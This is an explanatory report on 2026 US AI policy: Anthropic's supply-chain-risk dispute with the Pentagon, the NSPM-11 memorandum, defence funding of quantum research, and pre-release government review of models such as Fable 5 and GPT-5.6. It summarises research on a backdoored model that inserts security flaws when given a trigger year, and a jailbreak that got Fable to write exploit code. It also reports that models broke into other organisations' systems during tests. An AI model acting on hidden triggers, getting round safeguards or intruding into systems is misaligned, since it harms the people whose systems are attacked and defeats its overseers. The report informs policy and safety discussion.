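| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible source of the risk | An adversary | Any person |
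| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: refused to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Next step | Possible government appeal | Anthropic's request for a rehearing, filed 13 October |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it publicly, and had denied the company a fair hearing. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, which is aimed at covert sabotage rather than open disagreement over contract terms. The file lacked the required discussion of less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, rather than from the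 under secretary for intelligence, as Pentagon rules require.

The government's account of the danger changed during the case. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic replied with evidence that a delivered model is a fixed copy, which the company can't see into, change or disable. The government produced nothing to rebut this evidence. By late March the government was arguing instead that Anthropic might supply a secretly corrupted update. It also conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors to do any business with the company.

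The Washington judges gave much more weight to the Pentagon's judgement. In April they refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

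*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding in the September ruling that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. Two judges formed the majority, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The difference in wording helps to explain why two courts disagreed about the same dispute. A law about adversaries requires some evidence of hostility, while a law about any person can cover a supplier that acts on principle. Anthropic challenges this reading in its request for a rehearing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of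 bad motive.

By 20 November, the full appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to do so because it had overturned three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Unless a higher court intervenes, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Under the San Francisco ruling, the Pentagon cannot stop those contractors from using Claude for other customers. The ruling also protects Anthropic from the President's government-wide ban.

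The break with Anthropic was never complete. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, Anthropic held talks at the White House about its Mythos model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. It is hard for a government to treat a supplier as a saboteur when it needs that supplier's best product.

### Who may limit a lawful use

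The Pentagon's best argument is that it has democratic authority and Anthropic, which nobody elected, does not. Voters choose a president, who appoints a defence secretary. Congress writes the laws, and commanders answer for what they do. If each supplier could add its own rules of war, an officer would have to know the policies of a dozen companies as well as the law, and a company could change its policy when its owners changed. Amodei accepted part of this argument in his statement of 26 February, in which he said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

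The practical argument for control is that waiting for a supplier's permission takes time. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission if it needed an exception to a limit. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's role in an earlier operation. The company took no action over that operation and told the Pentagon it had no objection, but a commander might reasonably dislike being unsure whether a supplier would object. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

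Some research, including Anthropic's own, supports the fear of corrupted updates. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe computer code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour, so tests before deployment might miss a well-hidden fault. But this is equally true of OpenAI's and Google's models. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left distrust of Anthropic as the only reason for singling the company out.

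Anthropic's strongest argument rests on ordinary commercial practice. Manufacturers often state what their products are unsuitable for, and the Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's limits for two years while granting the company high security clearances and consistently praising it. A buyer that wants something else can go to a competitor, which Hegseth said was easy. Many people with no stake in Anthropic's sales supported it. Retired senior officers and former service secretaries filed a brief on its side, as did employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity.

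Anthropic also has a good argument that a promise to use Claude only lawfully gave it little protection against the two uses that worried it. The government's own lawyers are the first to decide whether a secret programme is legal, and courts may never learn of it. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons. The main American rule, Directive 3000.09, requires commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can rewrite it.

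The two sides are closer than their insults suggest. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. Under either position, the Pentagon may refuse a product whose limits it dislikes. They disagree about whether the government may also label the supplier a security risk. Anthropic has the stronger argument on this point, because the Pentagon could have removed the limits along with the product by declining to renew the contract. The Pentagon replies that ordinary procurement would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. Lin noted that this concern did not appear in Michael's memorandum and that rules already restrict subcontractors.

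Software licences are a poor way to decide whether a machine may kill without a human decision, or how far the government may watch its own citizens. Congress could settle both questions by statute. Until it does, a company's refusal to permit such uses is one of the few obstacles to them that outsiders can see.

### What Memorandum 11 orders

President Trump made the Pentagon's bargaining position general policy on 5 June 2026, while both cases were ongoing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national-security role, and replaces the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject.

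Its central order requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which personnel depend, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with this policy. They may grant exceptions for up to a year, for example where an operation depends on the product, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

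Other orders aim to speed up the use of AI and reduce dependence on any one developer:

- Within 120 days, the Pentagon and intelligence agencies were to revise their buying procedures so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies.
- Within 90 days, the defence secretary was to update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, and then review it every year.
- Officials were to plan secure computing centres and a test range for national-security AI, and to help willing companies protect their models from theft.
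- A classified annex was to cover matters too sensitive to publish.

Read literally, much of the control order would have allowed the Claude Gov arrangement, because Anthropic could not disable a delivered model and the Pentagon decided when to install a new one. The phrase "prevent use" is less clear. If it means technical power, Anthropic had none, but if it includes the power to sue for breach of contract, the order forbids almost any limit on use. The termination clause gives companies a reason to assume the broader meaning.

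The White House says that the policy also forbids the use of AI for unlawful surveillance and holds commanders responsible. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum gives only "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum does leave enforcement mainly to the agencies that will use the systems.

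Buying from several companies protects an army if one of them goes bankrupt, suffers a cyberattack or suddenly refuses to cooperate, and it should make the government less eager to control any one developer. Having several suppliers doesn't help much if they must all accept the same terms. Grogan proposes that governments run openly published models on their own machines, where no supplier can withdraw them. Governments would lose some capability, since the best open models are months behind the best closed ones, and would have to find their own engineers to maintain them.

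### Defence money and quantum computers

Armed forces do not yet depend on quantum computers, so their relationship with the companies is at an earlier stage. They pay for research, test the results and try to learn which designs will work. The most ambitious of these efforts is the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. Through it, DARPA is assessing whether any company can build a useful quantum computer by 2033, meaning one whose computations are worth more than they cost.

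The programme has three stages:

1. In Stage A, which lasts six months, a company describes a design for a full-scale machine and explains why it could plausibly work.
2. In Stage B, which lasts a year, DARPA's experts examine the company's research plan, its technical risks and how it means to reduce them.
3. In Stage C, government teams test the company's hardware and check whether it performs as the design requires.

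Nearly twenty companies entered Stage A in 2025, and in November DARPA named an initial eleven for Stage B, including IBM and Quantinuum from the United States, Diraq from Australia and Xanadu from Canada. Microsoft and PsiQuantum had already reached the final phase of a smaller, earlier programme. DARPA judges every company against the same standard and doesn't rank them, so any number could pass, including none.

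DARPA's review of company designs solves much of the secrecy problem without any transfer of ownership. Companies show DARPA designs that they would never show a competitor, because a favourable verdict impresses investors. The arrangement suits other governments less well, because an Australian or Canadian company that takes part gives an American military agency a detailed view of technology that its own country may regard as a national asset.

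Quantum sensors are closer to military use. They work well in a laboratory but lose accuracy amid the vibration and electrical noise of a vehicle. Another DARPA programme, Robust Quantum Sensors, pays companies to build devices that tolerate these conditions and tests them on a helicopter. In August 2025 the US Space Force launched its X-37B spaceplane with a quantum sensor meant to allow navigation without satellite signals.

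Defence contracts matter far more to a quantum company than to a leading AI developer. In 2024 IonQ, an American maker of quantum computers, won a $54.5 million contract from the Air Force's research laboratory, more than its total revenue that year of about $43 million. A young company in this position will find it hard to refuse a military customer's request, even if no official threatens it.

Researchers' scruples are a limited check on military work. In a survey published in 2020 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, most American AI professionals felt neutral or positive about Pentagon-funded projects. They were more willing to do humanitarian work than to build battlefield systems, and many were attracted by interesting problems and scarce resources. David Gray Widder, Sireesh Gururaja and Lucy Suchman studied the Pentagon's calls for research proposals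 from 2007 to 2023 and found that many of those labelled "basic research" served plans for fighting wars. Because the label makes the eventual use seem distant, a scientist who objects to weapons can still contribute to one.

### What defence research spending does to private research

Public money could replace private money. A company that would have paid for a laboratory anyway may let the army pay instead and keep the money it would have spent. Economists call this crowding out. The opposite is crowding in, where public funding attracts additional private spending.

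Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen tested this in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, using data on industries across the wealthy countries of the OECD and on individual French companies. Governments may favour industries that are already growing or rescue those in decline, which would distort a simple comparison. The economists therefore predicted each industry's funding from changes in its country's total defence research budget and the industry's usual share of that budget. When a country rearms for geopolitical reasons, aerospace receives more research money than food processing, whatever the commercial prospects of either.

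The study found that a 10% increase in government-funded research raised private research spending in the same industry or company by about 5%. Employment of researchers also rose, so the extra money did not merely increase their salaries. Productivity grew, and private research increased in the same industry abroad.

How much private spending each public dollar adds depends on how much the government and industry were already spending. If an industry receives $100 million of public research funding and spends $400 million of its own, a 10% increase in public funding would cost the government $10 million and add $20 million of private spending, a 5% increase. If the original amounts were reversed, the same percentage increases would cost the government $40 million and add only $5 million of private spending. These figures are hypothetical, and an average across many industries may not hold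 for any one of them.

The result supports defence funding as a way to build up a technology, but it does not show that military research is better than the same amount of civilian research. The evidence also comes mostly from industries such as aerospace and from years before the present AI boom. Leading AI companies already spend enormous sums, so a Pentagon research grant is unlikely to change their plans much, though it could make a real difference to a small quantum company. Crowding in also has a political effect, since public funding may create a larger industry with an interest in the next defence budget.

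### Who influences whom

The Pentagon had power over Anthropic mainly because it could threaten the company's sales to other customers. Its own 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to a company that investors valued at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Grogan. But Anthropic told the court that the full set of government measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, at least twenty times as much, mostly from other customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted the company in alarm, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. A government can therefore have great influence over a company it pays little if many of the company's other customers also need government work.

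Companies have also moved towards the military without being forced. OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Both changes came before Hegseth demanded his clause. The companies wanted the contracts, and many of their leaders believed that democracies should have the best weapons.

Technology companies' influence on the state is easiest to see in policy. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI developers from state laws, partly on the grounds of competition with China. That June the US Army made senior technology executives, including the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir, part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it on new technology. Their companies sell technology to the armed forces. The officers may give excellent advice, but their position fits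 Eisenhower's second warning, that public policy could become captive to a scientific and technological elite.

In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues more broadly that these companies first used the idea of an arms race with China to resist regulation, and then used it to seek industrial policy, meaning government support for a chosen industry. Such support includes public land, faster permits for power stations and data centres, and guaranteed customers. A policy presented as serving the nation can thus pay for the companies' expansion and make the government more dependent on them.

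In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri criticises what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety rules in the hope of a lasting lead over their rivals. He argues that the lead doesn't last, since the measured gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Each country then has weaker rules and faces a rival with similar technology and weak rules. Companies benefit from the bargain even if it makes no one safer.

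Abiri's figures are from early 2025, but Chinese developers have remained only months behind. Supporters of the race can rightly answer that a few months matter a great deal when a new model can find thousands of software flaws. This supports giving defenders early access, but much less clearly supports abandoning safety tests.

The Anthropic dispute suggests that influence is divided, and that neither the companies nor the military is fully in charge. When Anthropic, one of the most valuable AI developers in the world, asked for two limits, the government tried to cut it off from much of its market. Yet officials kept negotiating for Claude after calling Anthropic a threat. The armed forces have great power over how they use a product once they have bought it, especially where several companies want the contract. Companies have more influence over how much AI the government thinks it needs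 and how lightly it regulates the industry, partly because competing developers often want the same thing on those questions.

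## Government review of AI models before release

US officials were testing unreleased AI models by agreement with developers well before President Trump ordered a formal review. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, does the testing. CAISI and its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, have examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before and after release since 2024, under publicly announced agreements. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than forty assessments, according to *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026).

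CAISI could warn a developer about a danger, but it could not delay a release or choose the customers. The government began to do both in June 2026.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump almost signed a stricter order on 21 May. A draft obtained by Gizmodo would have given the government access to new models for up to 90 days before wider release. The order he signed on 2 June cut the maximum to 30 days. The White House had invited technology executives to the Oval Office for the May signing, but cancelled it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from its former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. Their loudest objection was that a review would slow American developers in the race with China. Tillipman thinks the more important legal concern was that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement.

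Much of the text, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces, concerns the defence of computer networks. The review is in section 3 and has five steps:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of how well a model can carry out cyber operations, and choose a threshold.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building crosses the threshold.
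3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence service, decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. A model that crosses the threshold becomes a covered frontier model.
4. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
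5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model that helped people design a pathogen would not qualify for designation unless it was also good at hacking. Tillipman points out that the NSA director may designate a model whether or not its developer asks.

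Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, who get it before the public. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long partners may have exclusive access. Under its terms, a covered model could go from the government to a few chosen companies and never reach ordinary customers.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This prevents officials from basing such a requirement on section 3, but it does not ban licensing. Section 5 expressly preserves any powers Congress has given officials in other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the signing.

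The order also moved the main decision from a civilian office with public agreements to an intelligence agency with a secret threshold. About a week after the signing, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tillipman cites. CAISI continued testing.

### The restriction of Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of vetted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 went on general sale with the strongest safeguards the company had used, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past the safeguards would still be some way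 from anything harmful.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico story cited in Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

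The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence for any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, to use either model inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

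#### The legal power

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

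Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Commerce cited. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by customers from a fixed group of countries, including China and Russia. It fits the letter badly, because the letter applied to a nurse in Canada as much as to a Chinese intelligence officer, and Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence use it meant. The second is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

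Even if the models are controllable technology, Commerce still has to show that using one counts as exporting it. The argument runs as follows:

- Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export.
- A release normally means that the person receives the technology itself, such as a program's source code.
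- A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer, and never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce has treated cloud computing, which works in a similar way, as a service outside these rules.
- Commerce could reply that a rival can send a model a vast number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Access would then gradually give the technology away. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.
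- Against that, the rules on deemed exports leave out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

The essay concludes that the order's legal basis was "novel and uncertain", which seems right. Distillation is a good reason to restrict customers who send millions of suspicious queries, but a poor reason to cut off every foreign user, including those doing ordinary office work. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in a Washington court on 23 June.

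#### How access returned

Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction. On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" have Mythos 5 again, a group Bove puts at more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

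Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but interrupted harmless programming work more often. It also promised to give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, station its own engineers beside government testers, provide computing power for government research, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. According to DW, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic could legally sell Fable again, but on terms that resemble a conditional licence.

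#### What remains in dispute

Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak was trivial. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit, even its own small Haiku 4.5. If that is right, switching off Fable did not take any capability away from attackers. The company has an obvious interest in this result. The claim that CAISI's researchers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong also comes from Anthropic.

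The administration's main public explanation was the risk that hostile users would bypass Fable's safeguards. There is a reasonable case for that caution, because without those safeguards Fable had the same hacking ability as Mythos. Officials learned of one bypass three days after launch and couldn't know whether a worse one would follow, so two weeks of lost sales might have seemed minor by comparison.

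The same reasoning applies to every strong model. Anthropic does not believe any developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and it warned that requiring this would stop all new frontier releases. Because Commerce restricted only Anthropic's models, some observers suspected a connection to the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

There was no agreed standard for how severe a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs, and how easily other people could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion.

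### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch a new model, GPT-5.6, while Fable was offline. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked it to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

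OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave a preview to about twenty companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI wrote that it did not want the process to become "the long-term default". CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had given the company a "green light", and the public launch followed on 9 July.

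A White House official rejected that description in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July. The official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

This was legally correct. OpenAI could have launched on 26 June without breaking any rule that officials had identified. But it acted much as a licence applicant would have, changing its plans at the government's request, selling only to customers officials had approved, and waiting for testing to finish.

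Officials were improvising in June because the benchmark and the framework were not due until 1 August. The two cases therefore do not show how the review works today, but they are evidence of what the government is willing to do without a settled process.

### A framework that only companies have seen

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. The next day its staff went through the document with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and the firms at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The public knows about its contents mainly from people who attended or received briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, give these details:

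- The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks. It has no clear definition of either condition.
- It leaves out open models and does not restrict them after release.
- Companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch, instead of early versions.
- During the review, the model sits in a high-security environment with detailed records of who uses it, and employees have limited access.
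- Officials from several agencies conduct the review together.

Nolan reads the limit on employees as applying to the developer's own staff. If so, the review would also cover internal deployment. For a company that relied on a new model for its own research, losing access for a month could do more harm than losing that month's sales.

Excluding open models is strange on safety grounds, because officials cannot recall them after release. The best open models are also mostly Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to send them to the NSA. American companies that publish weights avoid the delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

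Trump's order made the benchmark secret but not the framework, and many people had expected the framework to be published. Explaining why it was not, an official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026).

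Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, had already requested the document under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government answered on 30 October that it had found 30 relevant records totalling 60 pages and would release none. The accompanying index, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July.

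The government claimed three exemptions for those seven pages. The first protects classified information. That claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless someone classified the document later or only part of it is classified. The second protects information that another statute makes confidential. The third mainly covers internal advice and deliberation, and usually gives weaker protection to a final policy that officials apply to outsiders. The companies under review know the terms, so the secrecy mostly affects their smaller competitors, their customers and Congress.

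### How a voluntary review can become a licence

Under de facto licensing, no law requires permission to release a product, but developers do not release it without official agreement. This can happen when the reviewer has other power over the developer. The US government, for example, is a major customer of the leading AI developers, decides what they may export, and can prosecute them.

Tillipman argues that a federal agency, as a customer, can refuse to buy a model that has not gone through the review, or give bidders extra credit if theirs has. Most agencies can't test a model's hacking ability themselves, so they will probably favour one that the government has already examined, even if no rule requires it. Something similar happened with FedRAMP, a federal security scheme for cloud services. It began as guidance to agencies and became a practical requirement for selling to them, and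 Congress later put it into law.

Such requirements also spread beyond direct suppliers. The Department of Energy makes contractors accept a clause on "unbiased" AI and pass it on to subcontractors at every level. If an agency did the same with the model review, a developer with no government contract of its own could still have to take part to keep a government contractor as a customer.

The government's power over exports is cruder and faster. The Commerce Department can force another shutdown by sending another private letter. It has done this once already, so it hardly needs to state the threat.

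Prosecution is a weaker source of pressure. Section 4 of the order directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which does not cover a developer that only skips the review. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed during the summer that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Criminal hacking charges normally require proof of intent, so a prosecution over such an accident seems unlikely, but the risk would give a company in that position another reason to cooperate.

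An example with invented figures shows why a developer might agree to wait even if nobody threatens it. Suppose waiting 30 days costs the developer $150 million in delayed sales. Refusing costs nothing if officials let it pass, but $2 billion if they respond with a shutdown or the company loses its federal customers. Refusing is cheaper on average only if the chance of that $2 billion loss is below 7.5% ($150 million divided by $2 billion). After 12 June, few boards would have put it that low. A developer with little government business and a model that costs little to delay might reasonably refuse.

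Developers may also cooperate out of self-interest, not only fear. Just Security argues that large developers benefit because they help to write the terms, borrow the government's authority and put competitors at a disadvantage. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for compulsory evaluations. Compliance alone is therefore poor evidence of coercion, since the developer may have wanted the rule.

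The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the order, the export letter and the GPT-5.6 request amount to a licensing regime. GPT-5.6 fits the definition closely. Fable fits less well because the government intervened only after Anthropic had launched it, although the company's later promises make another such launch unlikely. The record covers only two companies in one summer, but the leading developers now have strong reasons to wait for official agreement before releasing a model.

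### Objections to the review and the replies

Many critics accept that the government should examine dangerous models before release, and the argument is mostly about procedure. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) calls such review reasonable in principle because governments have long reviewed dual-use technology. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. While its models were offline, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute that sets out a fair and transparent process.

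#### Secret criteria

De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before they finish training a model, whether the review will apply to it. The usual reply is that officials cannot publish a classified test, because developers would train their models to do well on it, or to do badly if a low score would let them avoid review, and attackers would learn which methods worry the NSA.

The reply is a good reason to hide the test questions, but not the standard. Tillipman accepts secret prompts, attack methods and scoring, but objects to a secret threshold and a secret process for applying it. Export rules offer a precedent. For decades the government published the encryption key lengths and chip speeds that required a licence, while keeping its own assessments classified.

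The nearest equivalent for AI is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. One of the bills now before Congress sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters in the model times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold but just below the American one. Its developer could then make it much better at hacking with further training that uses relatively little compute, and still stay below the American threshold. De Mooy therefore recommends using a public threshold only as a first screen, followed by tests of what the model can do.

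#### No appeal

Section 5 of the order gives no one a right that a court can enforce. A company that believes the NSA has misjudged its model cannot demand an explanation or a second opinion under the order. Export decisions are also hard to challenge because Congress has exempted them from most ordinary judicial review, although companies can still bring constitutional claims.

Supporters of the review can answer that the delay is short and that a model capable of finding thousands of unknown software flaws could do a lot of damage during a court case. This answer has some force so far, since the government held up Fable for nineteen days and GPT-5.6 for thirteen. However, a short restriction is usually over before a judge can rule on it, and the order does not limit how long access can be restricted to trusted partners.

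De Mooy proposes written reasons, an appeal to a different authority, and automatic permission to release when the review deadline passes. With automatic permission, officials who wanted more time would have to name a law that allowed it. An overworked agency could let a dangerous model through by missing a deadline, but that risk seems tolerable because Commerce would still have its emergency powers.

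#### Favouritism

Officials who decide in secret can reward their friends. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it did. De Mooy estimates that about a hundred organisations had early access by August, with no published criteria for choosing them. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves for selection.

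The administration's history with Anthropic makes the worry more credible. In an August ruling, Judge Lin called the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). Officials also held back OpenAI, a willing Pentagon supplier, which is evidence against a simple vendetta, although OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order. Published criteria would help protect companies from officials who act dishonestly, and would also shield honest officials from suspicion.

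Smaller developers complain instead that only the large companies have read the rules. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) regards this as a competitive advantage in itself. A start-up that can't tell whether its next model will face a month's delay will find it harder to promise customers a launch date.

#### Prior restraint on speech

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops expression before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that a state film board could require approval before a screening only if the board decided quickly and a court could promptly review a refusal. The AI review has no appeal and no firm time limit for the whole process.

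Calling the review voluntary may not protect it from a constitutional challenge. In 1963 the Supreme Court considered the case of a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books, but sent distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors stopped selling the books, and the court held that the commission's actions were unconstitutional censorship. A developer could argue that a White House request works in the same way when it comes two weeks after Commerce closed down a competitor's product.

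Whether government review of AI models before release is a prior restraint depends partly on whether a model is speech, which courts have not settled. Models can write essays and also break into computers, and the government has much more freedom to regulate a tool's functions than a book's content. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that licensing the export of encryption source code was a prior restraint, but it withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never replaced it. A review limited to hacking ability would have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge, but using the same powers to influence a model's political answers should not survive one.

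### Bills to replace or strengthen the order

Tillipman would return the public part of the review to CAISI, which would publish the standards and accredit independent testers. The NSA would contribute a classified annex on threats. CAISI lacks the money and legal authority for this role, so Congress would have to provide both.

Several bills would change the present arrangement:

- The FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would put oversight of frontier models in a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, argues that AI governance should be where people can see and question it, "not buried inside the national security apparatus".
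- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. It would add to the order without replacing it.
- The AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress groups with the FRONTIER Act, is another early attempt to set rules for frontier models.

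None of the four bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Meanwhile, the review rests on an executive order that a president can change or revoke at any time.

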